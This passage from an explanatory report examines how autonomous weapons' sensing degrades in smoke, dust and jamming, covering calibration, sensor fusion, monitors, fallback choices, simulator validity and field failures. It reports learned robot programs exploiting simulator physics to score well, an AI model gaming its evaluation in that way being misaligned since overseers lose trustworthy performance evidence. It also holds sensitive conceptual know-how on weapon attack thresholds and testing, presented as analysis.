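In thick fog, the results were erratic. A larger detector trained on clear images found nothing in the same video before fog removal, so its tracking accuracy was 0. After fog removal, its accuracy fell to −0.58 because it made more errors than there were true positions to find. In the Army's smoke trial, the best of the seven methods raised one detector's score on drone images from 38 to 50 per cent, but five of them lowered YOLOX's score.

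Software can also produce a clear picture of something nobody can see in the original. *Enhancing the quality of gauge images captured in smoke and haze scenes* (2026) tested smoke removal on pictures of industrial gauges under artificial smoke. In the densest case, the gauge was invisible to the naked eye. An older method made the smoke in the images worse, while a neural network called AECR-Net removed it. The network may have amplified faint traces of the gauge or, like the program that turns radar echoes into floor plans, filled in details based on its training data.

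Neither approach can recover information that never reached the sensor. If a tank and a lorry produce the same few grey pixels through dust, more training will not help the software tell them apart. The most useful output would then be a low confidence score for both.

### Why a confidence score can stay high

Many classifiers first calculate a raw score *z* for each possible label, then convert these scores into probabilities:

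p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here p_k is the probability for label *k*, and the sum covers all the labels. Suppose the raw scores for a vehicle in clear air are 10 for tank, 6 for lorry and 4 for tractor. The formula gives tank a probability of 98 per cent. Dust then weakens the evidence for every label, and the raw scores drop to 5, 1 and −1. The probability for tank is still 98 per cent, because the formula uses only the differences between the scores and none of the labels is for an unreadable image.

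Detectors often include a "no object" label or score each label separately, so weak evidence lowers the confidence score. This is why fog mostly causes missed detections. But noise can also add false evidence for a label. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) found that existing methods made confident wrong predictions based on noisy patterns unrelated to the object.

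A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains, a calibrated detector should be right about 80 per cent of the time when its score is 0.8. A model can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident in dust. The following invented figures are for 1,000 objects that the software labels as military lorries with a score of 0.9.

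| Condition | Objects | Correctly labelled | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Dust | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The software is perfectly calibrated overall, but in dust it is wrong three times as often as its confidence score implies. Testers would find this only by calculating the error rate for dust separately.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks are often overconfident, and Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration tends to get worse as the data moves further from the training set. Confidence scores can also become too low, and the error may vary with an object's type or distance.

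A common correction divides all the raw scores by a fixed number, which engineers choose using held-back images. Dividing 10, 6 and 4 by 2 lowers the probability for tank from 98 to 84 per cent. The division does not change which label comes first, so a wrong label stays wrong. A number chosen for clear air may also be unsuitable for dust. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a test on artificially fogged street images in which another kind of recalibration made the confidence scores more accurate, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

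Newer methods adjust the confidence correction to each input. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) measures how unusual the software's internal features for an object are compared with those from normal data, and corrects the software's confidence accordingly. The paper reports better calibration than standard methods in tests on ten kinds of camera and lidar degradation at three levels of severity. This can make a weapon's software better at indicating when it may be wrong, but it does not recover missed targets.

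### Two sensors in the same dust

Sensor fusion can recover some of those targets, because one sensor may detect what another misses. A radar and a camera together can also locate an object more precisely than either could alone, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10 per cent of targets. If their misses are independent, both miss the same target in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent of cases. Now suppose that dust is present 20 per cent of the time, and that each sensor misses 45 per cent of targets in dust and 1.25 per cent otherwise. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, but the share that both miss is

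0.2 × 0.45² + 0.8 × 0.0125² ≈ 0.04

Now 4 per cent of targets go undetected by both sensors, four times as many as the simple multiplication predicted. In dust alone, the figure is 20 per cent. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this, because each misses 10 per cent of targets in both calculations.

Cameras and lidars fail together in dust because both use wavelengths much shorter than a radar's. *GO* (2025), a paper on data for off-road robots, describes both as highly susceptible to dust, rain and snow. A radar that misses 10 per cent of targets with or without dust would be a better partner for the camera, because the two would both miss the same target only 4.5 per cent of the time in dust. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) compared sensor combinations for cars. Those with radar did better in fog and snow, while the camera and lidar pair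 got much worse in rain and snow. However, a small radar may detect an object without identifying it.

Software can also make failures coincide. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks with different designs on separate data and compared their mistakes on simple images. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation near 0.6, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that they always failed together. For two recognisers that each miss a share *p* of targets and have an error correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

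p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.1 and ρ at 0.6, this is 6.4 per cent. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation but did not remove it. The images were much simpler than battlefield scenes, so the 0.6 figure may not apply to a weapon, but the experiment shows that buying two recognition programs from different suppliers would not guarantee independent errors.

Adding a bad sensor can make the result worse than using one good sensor alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and misalignment lowered the scores of advanced camera and lidar systems by 5 to 16 percentage points in a scene-labelling task. A method that estimated each sensor's reliability and gave less weight to the worse one lost only 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for a strong competing method.

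This approach needs at least one good sensor. *MSC-Bench* (2025) found that driving software was especially vulnerable when damage affected both camera and lidar. One sensor may also account for most of the performance. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), a system scored 67 per cent with both sensors and 64 per cent with lidar alone. The best camera-only system in the comparison scored 35 per cent. The camera therefore adds little while the lidar works and cannot fully replace the lidar if it fails.

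Fusion methods can also mask the degradation of one sensor without identifying which sensor is faulty, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The combined output may look normal until a second sensor fails, so the weapon needs a separate check on each sensor.

### Detecting abnormal input

The simplest checks measure the data directly. Software can calculate an image's contrast, count lidar echoes or compare a camera's estimate of movement with the inertial unit's. *Ultra-Fusion* (2026), a civilian system for estimating a vehicle's position, uses camera data only when the image has enough recognisable points and those points are well spread and fit the estimated movement. Otherwise it relies on its other sensors.

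Learned monitors compare an image's internal features with those of normal images and calculate an abnormality score. Researchers assess these monitors with two measures:

- AUROC is the chance that a random abnormal image gets a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. A perfect monitor scores 100 per cent and a coin toss 50 per cent.
- FPR95 is the share of abnormal images that the monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of normal ones. Lower is better.

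*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect unfamiliar objects in images with severe digital damage. Six standard methods had average AUROCs between 63 and 72 per cent and FPR95s between 77 and 85 per cent, which means they accepted about four out of five unfamiliar objects as familiar. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested monitors based on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Their AUROC was more than 20 per cent lower on damaged images than on clean ones.

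Heavy smoke changes the whole image and should be much easier to detect than an unfamiliar object, so these figures do not mean that monitors overlook four out of five smoke clouds. The figures are more relevant to the next step, when the software must decide whether a shape in the smoke is a type of vehicle it has learned or something else. Smoke can hide the details that distinguish an unfamiliar tractor from those vehicles.

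Researchers also differ on what a monitor should flag. Some tests count it as an error if the monitor rejects a damaged image of a familiar object, since a good classifier might still label it correctly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that monitors should detect such damage because it can make the classifier unreliable. For a weapon, a monitor is useful if it flags labels that are likely to be wrong, because flagging every dusty image would reject many correct identifications and accepting every familiar object would let through many errors.

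Recognition software can be more accurate when a monitor first rejects suspicious images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the more strictly a monitor filtered road images, the more accurately another program labelled the rest. But stricter filtering also leaves the software with fewer images, and a weapon approaching a target cannot go without them for long.

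On video at 25 images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal images raises a false alarm every four seconds on average. If the monitor raised an alarm only after three flagged images in a row, false alarms would occur about once in 11 hours, assuming that errors in successive images are independent. In practice, successive images are very similar, so false alarms would be more frequent than that. Waiting for more images also delays the response to a real problem.

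No monitor can be designed for every cause of failure. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) warned, in a statement about its report on data and autonomous systems, that some failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

### From a warning to a response

Once a monitor raises a warning, the software has to estimate how much to trust the data. The estimate may differ between objects in the same picture. Weather often affects everything in view, but distance or a parked vehicle may obscure only one object. *SARFusion* (2026), a method for cars, combines a reliability estimate for the whole scene with evidence about each object.

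Designers then need a rule for how much confidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the target is correctly identified, B the value of a correct attack and H the harm of a wrong one. If holding fire counts as zero, attacking is worthwhile only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, which means

p > H / (B + H)

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, *p* must be above 0.9. This is not a legal test, because the law of war does not treat harm to civilians as a simple quantity to trade against military gain, but it shows why calibration matters. An object scored 0.95 would pass even if objects with that score in dust were correctly identified only 75 per cent of the time.

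The software can respond to a warning in five ways.

1. **Continue.** This is reasonable if the degradation does not affect the current task. A drone following a road may need only its edges, although it would need more detail to identify a vehicle.

2. **Switch sensor.** The weapon can use a thermal camera in oil smoke, for example, or give more weight to radar in dust. Switching fails if no remaining sensor measures what the task requires. *Ultra-Fusion* still failed when none of its sensors could measure movement in a particular direction.

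3. **Wait.** A drone can circle until the dust from an explosion settles. Dust behind a moving column may last as long as the column keeps driving, and the target may leave. A lorry travelling at 15 metres a second could be anywhere within 450 metres of its last position after half a minute. Waiting also uses up the battery, and a missile cannot circle at all.

4. **Abort.** The weapon can return, fly to a safe area or destroy itself. The first two need working navigation, and self-destruction needs a place where debris will do no harm. A drone diving at 40 metres a second has only two and a half seconds to turn away when it is 100 metres from the target. Unnecessary aborts also have a cost. Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for obstacles that may not exist, and Cummings (2026) reports that other vehicles running into the back of them account for half of their crashes, compared with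 about 30 per cent for human drivers.

5. **Ask the operator.** A person may recognise a scene that the software cannot, or may know from another source what is on the road. The US directive allows a weapon to seek further input when it cannot complete an engagement as planned. However, the operator may receive the same smoky picture as the software, and needs time to study it and a working radio link to answer.

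Before launch, the designers have to choose a fallback, which is the action the weapon takes when its software rates its sensing too poor to continue. They also have to specify what happens if the fallback fails. If the fallback is a request for help, for example, the software needs a time limit for the answer and another action to take if none arrives.

### How cautious a weapon should be

Suppose a drone approaches vehicles in smoke 100 times and, as in the calibration example, would identify them correctly 70 times and wrongly 30 times. A monitor then calls off some of the attacks. The table gives invented results for one monitor at three settings. Its AUROC is about 70 per cent, near the top of the range for damaged images in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, although that test measured detection of unfamiliar objects, not wrong labels.

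| Setting | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Attacks called off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 63 | 21 | 16 |
| Middle | 49 | 12 | 39 |
| Cautious | 28 | 3 | 69 |

The cautious setting prevents 18 of the wrong attacks that the bold setting allows, but it also prevents 35 correct ones. It gives the opponent an easy defence, since smoke alone stops more than two-thirds of attacks. Smoke stops few attacks under the bold setting, but one in four of those that go ahead hits the wrong object.

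A better monitor would improve this choice. A perfect one would allow all 70 correct attacks and none of the wrong ones, but smoke would still stop 30 attacks. To reduce that number, the weapon would need better recognition software or a sensor that works in smoke.

Commanders might reasonably choose different settings for different places. A wrong attack in a desert area with no civilians might only waste a drone on a decoy or a wreck, but on a road that farmers also use, it could kill someone. The right setting also depends on what else is likely to be in the area, which may change after launch.

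Jamming creates the same dilemma when the drone's fallback is to ask the operator. If the drone aborts whenever the link fails, the opponent can stop it with a jammer alone. If it continues, it does so without the operator, who might have recognised a tractor. Designers could let the drone continue only in areas where the commander has accepted that risk. But the drone would need an accurate position to apply the right rule, and the same jamming may prevent it from getting one.

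## Why success in simulation does not carry over to the field

Designers choosing between a bold and a cautious setting need to know how often each would lead their drone to attack correctly or wrongly in smoke. Staging a hundred live attacks for each setting is slow and expensive, so they will probably get most of these figures from a simulator. The figures are useful only if simulated smoke affects the drone much as real smoke would.

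The reality gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the real world. If a drone succeeds in 90 per cent of simulated attacks and 60 per cent of real ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. Many roboticists use the same term for the physical differences that cause it, such as simulated fog that is too even. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two and calls the difference in results the performance gap.

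Some errors in a simulator don't affect the result, such as a badly drawn sky in a radar test. A simulator can also give the right result for the wrong reasons. For example, if the simulated camera performs too well and the simulated targets are too hard to find, the two errors may cancel out until someone changes the targets.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two harmful outcomes. A simulator gives false confidence when its conditions are too mild to expose a real fault, and false alarms when it produces failures that never happen on the road. False confidence is the more serious problem for weapons because it can put a faulty one into service, while false alarms waste engineers' time.

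Nearly all the published measurements of the gap between performance in simulation and in the field come from civilian robots and cars. They show how the gap arises and how to measure it, but not how large it is for an autonomous weapon.

### How a simulator produces a sensor reading

A simulator produces a camera image from a three-dimensional model of terrain and vehicles. For each pixel, it calculates which surface is visible, how that surface reflects light, and how much of that light reaches the camera. It then adds blur and electronic noise and passes the image to the drone's software along with the drone's simulated position.

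Simulators take shortcuts at each step to save computing time. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) lists reflections, refraction, surface textures, sensor noise and delay among the effects that are hard to reproduce in robot simulators.

A simple way to add fog is to mix each pixel with the colour of the fog:

simulated brightness = T × surface brightness + (1 − T) × fog brightness

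T is the transmission, which the program calculates from the distance to the surface. If the program uses one fog density for the whole scene, distant objects fade smoothly. Real smoke is patchy, so a lorry may vanish and reappear within a few seconds. A tracker that works well in the simulated fog may still lose the lorry in real smoke.

A simulated lens is clean unless someone adds dirt. *SS-SFR* (2024), a study of simulated driving images, mentions earlier researchers who added realistic optical flaws but did not evaluate the resulting image quality. Without that check, nobody can tell whether the simulated flaws are as severe as real ones.

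A simple simulator also captures the image and the drone's direction at exactly the same instant, whereas on a real drone they may be 50 milliseconds apart. If the drone is turning at 60 degrees a second, the recorded direction is wrong by 3 degrees, and the software places a vehicle 500 metres away about 26 metres to one side. That error could put the vehicle on the wrong side of the permitted area's boundary.

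In bad weather, lidars simulated in game engines typically perform better than real ones. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialised lidar simulator that US Army testers use for unarmed, self-driving convoy trucks. They added it to their virtual test track because the commercial game engine behind the rest of the track models airborne particles poorly. The simulator follows each laser pulse to the first surface in its path, looks up how reflective that surface is, and calculates how much light returns, allowing for the angle at which the pulse strikes.

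Even a simulator that correctly weakens the lidar echo from a target may leave out the echoes from the dust itself. It would show a lorry fading from view, whereas a real lidar might report a solid object in front of the lorry. Fading makes the weapon miss a target, but a false object could make it track something that isn't there.

The Army's laboratory also has a quicker tool, which disrupts a chosen percentage of the lidar points in a partly random pattern. Purely random deletion would be a mild test. If it removed 70 per cent of all points, a mannequin that had returned 100 points would still return about 30, spread over its whole outline. A real cloud that blocked the same share of points in the scene might hide the mannequin completely.

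Simulated lidar echo strength is another weak point. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) describes training software to find objects in simulated lidar data from driving scenes. Adding simulated echo strength helped most in simulation but made detection worse on real data, which suggests that the software had learned a pattern that exists only in the simulator. The dust filter from the building-site trials, which deletes faint echoes, could fail in the same way if engineers set its threshold in simulation.

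### Flight and the opponent

The simulator also has to model the drone's movement, which determines where its sensors point. Simulators rarely model the battery, for example, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. Battery voltage drops under heavy load and depends on temperature and age, and the motors weaken as it falls. After a long search, a real drone may therefore turn more slowly than the simulated one when it begins to attack.

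Turbulence is too chaotic for simple models to capture fully, so simulators often ignore it or replace it with random noise that has no pattern in time or space. This makes long interruptions in sensing look far rarer than they are. Suppose a drone fails to detect its target in 30 per cent of images. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about six in a million. If they come from gusts of dust that each last for dozens of images, ten failures in a row will be common.

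People are even harder to model. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated humans typically follow predefined movements with a few basic reactions, and a robot may learn to exploit wrong assumptions about them. A simulated column of lorries might keep driving at the same speed after the first attack, whereas real drivers would probably scatter, head for trees or release smoke. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), an account of a DARPA research programme, warns that virtual scenarios are often more predictable than real ones, which leads to overconfidence in a system's decisions.

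Methods from the car industry don't solve this problem, because other drivers seldom try to make a car's sensors fail. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that civilian engineering methods are a sound basis for military software but still need validation under adversarial conditions. The institute offers itself as a partner for such work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument still holds, because a simulator contains only the countermeasures its programmers thought of.

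### A simulator checked only in clear air

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its output with real measurements. If all the measurements come from clear air, the comparison cannot reveal an error in the simulated smoke, because with no particles in the way, the simulator calculates a transmission of 1 whatever extinction coefficient it uses for smoke.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly gives dust the thermal coefficient of oil smoke, 0.02 square metres per gram instead of 0.26. In clear air, the simulated thermal images still match the real ones. With 10 grams of dust per square metre in the line of sight, the simulated camera receives 82 per cent of the signal, while a real one would receive about 7 per cent. A drone would then perform well in simulated dust and fail in real dust, even though its simulator had passed every check in clear air.

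The Army testers avoid this by comparing their lidar model with the real lidar at each stage and adjusting it. They build the model from the manufacturer's specifications, compare it with laboratory results, and then take the real lidar outdoors, first in clear air and later in rain, fog, snow and dust. They have to measure performance in bad weather themselves because manufacturers do not typically state how it falls with rain rate or dust concentration. A change to the lidar's built-in software may mean adjusting the model again. Bergin and colleagues do not report how closely the finished model matched the real lidar in dust, so their account supports the procedure but not a particular level of accuracy.

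### Software that exploits the simulator

Training can widen the gap between simulation and the field, because software that learns by trial and error keeps whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that works only in the simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear example from a study of nine programs that steer a small indoor robot to a given point.

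When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Some of the programs learned to run into obstacles and slide around them, cutting corners through space that a real robot could not enter. Their routes were even shorter than the shortest possible route that avoided the obstacles.

If simulated smoke always cleared after 20 seconds, a drone could learn to wait 20 seconds and would always succeed in the simulator. Engineers can also fit the software to the simulator by hand if they keep adjusting a detection threshold until the simulated score stops rising. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of performance in the field when it comes from the same simulator the engineers used to train and tune the software.

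### Measuring the gap

The most direct way to check whether simulated results carry over is to run the same test in the simulator and in the real world. Kadian and colleagues made a 3D scan of a laboratory and its obstacles and loaded it into their simulator. They matched the simulated robot's size and camera to those of the real one and ran the same code on both, which gave each of the nine programs a simulated score and a real one.

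They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which they called the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the simulated score of program *i*, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend. A negative value means programs that do better in simulation tend to do worse in reality.

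The researchers tested the simulator with the settings from a 2019 competition and again after changing a few of them, including the sliding.

| Simulator settings | Correlation for success | Correlation for success and short routes | Pairs of programs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.18 | 0.60 | 9 of 36 |
| Adjusted | 0.84 | 0.88 | 5 of 36 |

The competition's success rates were almost useless for predicting which program would succeed more often on a real robot. The adjusted simulator did much better, with a correlation of 0.84, but the researchers had picked its settings because they raised the correlation with the real runs, so that figure may be too high. It is also imprecise because only nine programs were tested, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97.

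How closely the simulator matches the real test also matters. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares several vision models for robots that push cubes, open drawers and find their way around. Scores on real robots had a correlation of −0.475 with scores from a general simulated benchmark, but 0.895 with scores from a simulation designed to match the real tasks. A weapon's score on a standard set of simulated scenarios could therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a particular kind of mission.

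Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. Suppose three drones succeed in 90, 80 and 70 per cent of simulated attacks but only 50, 40 and 30 per cent of real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, but each simulated score is 40 percentage points too high. A buyer could use this simulator to choose the best of the three, but it would badly mislead an official who has to decide whether any of them is good enough.

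*SimFoundry* (2026) also measures the severity of ranking errors. For each program, it takes the largest real difference in performance between that program and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across all programs. Swapping two drone programs with real success rates of 60 and 20 per cent therefore adds much more to the measure than swapping two with rates of 60 and 55 per cent.

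Researchers can compare a camera-based detector's errors on real and simulated images without flying anything. If the images do not match one to one, they can first look for similar examples in both sets. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) does this with a cone detector in a laboratory and a hallway. The detector, trained on simulated images, performed similarly in both simulated places, but its performance varied more between the real ones. Testing in only one real place might therefore have misrepresented the gap between simulation and reality.

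### Errors that cancel in a Dutch defence study

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues studied whether simulated images could help test military detectors, in work at the defence branch of TNO, a Dutch research organisation (*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, 2024). They compared detector errors on images of civilian traffic because matching real and simulated versions were available.

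One experiment used videos of a road junction in Eindhoven, taken by day and night, with and without rain, and a simulation of the same junction built in a game engine. Each condition had 60 labelled real images and 1,000 simulated ones. The table shows how the larger of two detectors performed. The score combines how well it found vehicles with how well it labelled them.

| Condition | Score, real | Score, simulated | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, simulated |
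|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 79% | 73% | 18% | 20% |
| Day, rain | 79% | 72% | 16% | 20% |
| Night, dry | 76% | 56% | 22% | 37% |
| Night, rain | 61% | 59% | 35% | 33% |

On a rainy night, the simulated score of 59 per cent was close to the real 61 only because two errors cancelled out, as the other rows show. The simulation made night too hard for the detector and rain too easy. Rain at night lowered the score by 15 points in the real images but raised it by 3 in the simulated ones.

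The simulation imitated rain by changing how the ground reflected light. Real rain also falls between the camera and the vehicles and may wet the lens, which could explain part of the difference. The real images for each condition came from a single 15-minute video, so differences in traffic may also have contributed.

A second experiment used five recorded drives in and around Karlsruhe and a virtual copy of each. On a forest road, the detector scored 86 per cent on the real images and 88 per cent on the copies, but produced 1,022 apparent false detections in the real images and only 267 in the copies. The researchers found that some of the "false" detections were real cars that nobody had labelled. The copy also lacked many objects from the original scene. A detector can therefore get similar overall scores on real and simulated images while making different errors, and error counts depend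 on careful labels as well as realistic images.

Neither set of real images included heavy fog or rainstorms. The virtual copies came with versions in simulated weather, but Fokkinga and colleagues left these out because they had no real images to compare them with. They concluded that simulations can approximate real performance, but that it is still hard to tell whether a particular simulation does. For dust and smoke, the main obstacle to checking this is the lack of real images.

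### The experience of carmakers and DARPA

The car industry has studied the gap between simulation and reality much more. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measured this gap or tried to reduce it in tests of automated driving. About 94 per cent of these reported some form of measurement or validation, but only 61, about a quarter, used more than one of four kinds of measure: what the sensors record, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe.

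Each kind of measure captures only part of the difference between simulation and reality. A detector may respond to simulated images as it would to real ones, yet the simulated car may still brake later than it would on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing one difference does not by itself show that simulated and real tests would produce the same verdict. For a weapon, the equivalent mistake would be to validate the images and then assume that the decision to attack was valid too.

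*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine experts from nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The companies had no fixed sequence of tests but chose each one for the evidence they needed, and often returned to simulation after a road test. One interviewee said that software simulation may be enough for some functions but cannot expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. Nine people, most of them contacts of the researchers, cannot represent the industry, but their account suggests that experienced developers still rely on physical tests when sensor effects matter.

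DARPA is trying a different approach with its TIAMAT programme, which Noorani and colleagues say aims to help robots move quickly from simulation into unfamiliar surroundings. They divide the gap between simulation and reality into perception, planning and control, and warn that problems can also arise in how the three work together. They call attempts to quantify the gap, including the correlation coefficient, "still mostly notional". That seems too harsh for the indoor robots, whose scores came from real runs, but it is fair for weapons, which lack comparable public measurements.

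They also argue that more realistic simulators will not be enough, partly because training in them takes too long for missions that commanders plan within 24 hours. TIAMAT's 14 teams are instead meant to use many simpler simulators, so that their software learns what different surroundings have in common. In the planned final, each team will get eight hours to adapt a four-legged robot to real terrain. The paper describes a plan and reports no results.

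TIAMAT uses the simpler simulators for training. This is compatible with the finding that a closely matched simulator predicts real results better, because that finding concerns predicting performance. If TIAMAT works, it could make weapons more capable and harder to certify, because software that adapts a few hours before a mission will differ from the version that passed the test.

### What simulation can reach

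Success in simulation sometimes carries over to the field. Aljalbout and colleagues cite racing drones that beat human champions using control software trained in simulation. A simulation doesn't have to be exactly realistic if the software can tolerate the remaining differences between it and the real world.

Live testing alone would also leave large gaps. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that automated cars kill no more people than human drivers. Later software changes can require new evidence. A weapon has far fewer opportunities for live tests, and some of the conditions that matter most, such as an attack near civilians, are too dangerous to stage.

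The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five smoke densities, five levels of jamming, four backgrounds, four sun angles and three kinds of decoy make 1,200, and testing each one once at four flights a day would take 300 days. A simulator could run them all overnight and repeat any of them with a single change. It also records exactly what is behind the smoke, which testers in real smoke may not know.

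Army testers can drop every message between a lead truck and the truck behind it to check that the second one stops. In one test, they placed a real truck on a vehicle treadmill, fed it simulated sensor data and made a virtual deer appear in front of it, and the truck stopped. Bergin and colleagues estimate that 2.5 hours of such testing would have revealed, at a fiftieth of the cost, problems in an earlier system that took eight to ten weeks to find on a track. This estimate comes from people who helped develop the test system, and they say live tests are still necessary.

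Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving their absence. If a drone attacks a tractor in simulated dust, testers can recreate the situation on a range and see whether the drone does the same there. But a million successful simulated runs may all depend on the same simplification in the simulator.

### What the Pentagon requires of a simulator

The US military has to accredit a simulation before using its results in place of live data in an operational test. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is good enough for a stated purpose, and the agency that runs the operational test normally makes it. The rules are in DoD Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), and cover software simulations, hardware-in-the-loop tests and models of enemy threats.

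The agency accredits a simulator only for an intended use. Before it does so, engineers must validate the simulator for the relevant part of the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the weapon may be used. Because a simulator may be valid in some conditions and not in others, their plan must list the conditions they will vary and describe any they will leave out that could significantly affect the results. The agency therefore cannot accredit a simulator for smoky conditions just because it matches real-world measurements in clear air.

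Engineers may not validate a simulator with the same data they used to build or adjust it. Under this rule, the correlation of 0.84 for the indoor robots would not count as validation, since the researchers used the real runs to choose the settings. They would need new runs, ideally with programs they had not used to choose the settings.

The manual allows some simulation in conditions that nobody has measured live, but it tells programmes to collect live data in a way that minimises such extrapolation. Where no live data exist, engineers can examine how strongly the results depend on each assumption, compare the simulator with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it. They can also validate the simulator's parts separately, for example by testing a sensor in a laboratory. Any results must come with a discussion of their limitations, and in some cases the lack of live data may prevent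 accreditation.

The manual also allows engineers to use a physical law to extend live results to conditions where they have no data, provided they understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty. This could work well for part of a smoke simulation, because the transmission law predicts how much light gets through smoke that engineers have measured. No comparable law predicts how a neural network will respond to the image, so engineers need to test that response with real images. They also need real images to test the effects of patchy smoke.

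DoD requires estimates of both random variation and constant error in the simulator. More runs reduce only the random variation. If 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated attacks succeed, random variation is about 0.6 percentage points either way, but the true success rate could still be 50 per cent if the simulated smoke is too thin.

The rules set no limit on how far a simulator may extrapolate, and each programme chooses how much uncertainty it will accept. For major programmes under central oversight, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also waive the requirement to accredit a simulator before its official runs. A certificate of accreditation is therefore informative only when read with the conditions it covers and the live data that supports it.

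### Patriot, Anduril and Helsing

Weapons can also perform poorly in combat after passing live tests, and sensing is not always the reason. Patriot, an American air-defence system with automatic modes, is a well-documented example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In another incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

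In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles, its main task in that war, had been a substantial success. But the system had failed in recognising friendly aircraft. The radio system used to identify them had worked poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Crews also lacked a good overall picture of the air traffic, and the largely automatic procedures were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

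The radar detected the aircraft, but the system misidentified them and nobody corrected the error in time. The task force did not blame dust or jamming. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, so an error that affects one friendly flight in 10,000 would occur about four times. A test with 100 friendly flights would have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Better testing alone would not have been enough, because the exercises had already exposed the identification problem and it remained unsolved.

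The evidence on newer weapons comes mainly from press reports. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described several setbacks at Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. During a US Navy trial that year, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running its software failed to carry out commands. In Ukraine, users of its Altius attack drone reportedly found that it crashed or missed its targets, and stopped using it in 2024. Anduril replied that such failures are a normal part of developing weapons and do not reveal fundamental flaws.

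The boats' reported problem was with commands, not degraded sensing. The Altius reports are more relevant, but a drone can crash or miss because of jamming, a mechanical fault or poor target recognition, and the public accounts do not give enough detail to tell these causes apart. Anduril's reply is reasonable for a failure during a trial but less convincing for a weapon that soldiers were already using in combat.

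In early 2026, Bloomberg reported that the HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, had problems during front-line trials in Ukraine. Citing a German defence ministry document, it described failed launches, jamming that cut the link to the operator, and drones without some of the AI functions Helsing had advertised. Helsing disputed the account.

If the report is accurate, each problem matters differently for certification. A failed launch has nothing to do with sensing. Onboard target recognition is supposed to overcome a jammed link, but a trial of a drone without that function cannot test whether it does. The trial would then be evidence against the drone as delivered, but would not show how well its full software copes with jamming.

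## What simulated and live trials together can prove

Even if the front-line trial of the HX-2 had produced a clear success rate, a buyer would have needed to know how many of the attacks took place under jamming, because a success rate depends on both the weapon and the conditions. Testers have to separate the effects of the two, usually with few live flights and a simulator they only partly trust.

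### One success rate from several conditions

Suppose a drone attacks the right target in 99 per cent of attempts in clear air, 70 per cent in dust and 40 per cent under jamming. If half of its trials take place in clear air, 30 per cent in dust and 20 per cent under jamming, its overall success rate is

0.5 × 99% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 78.5%

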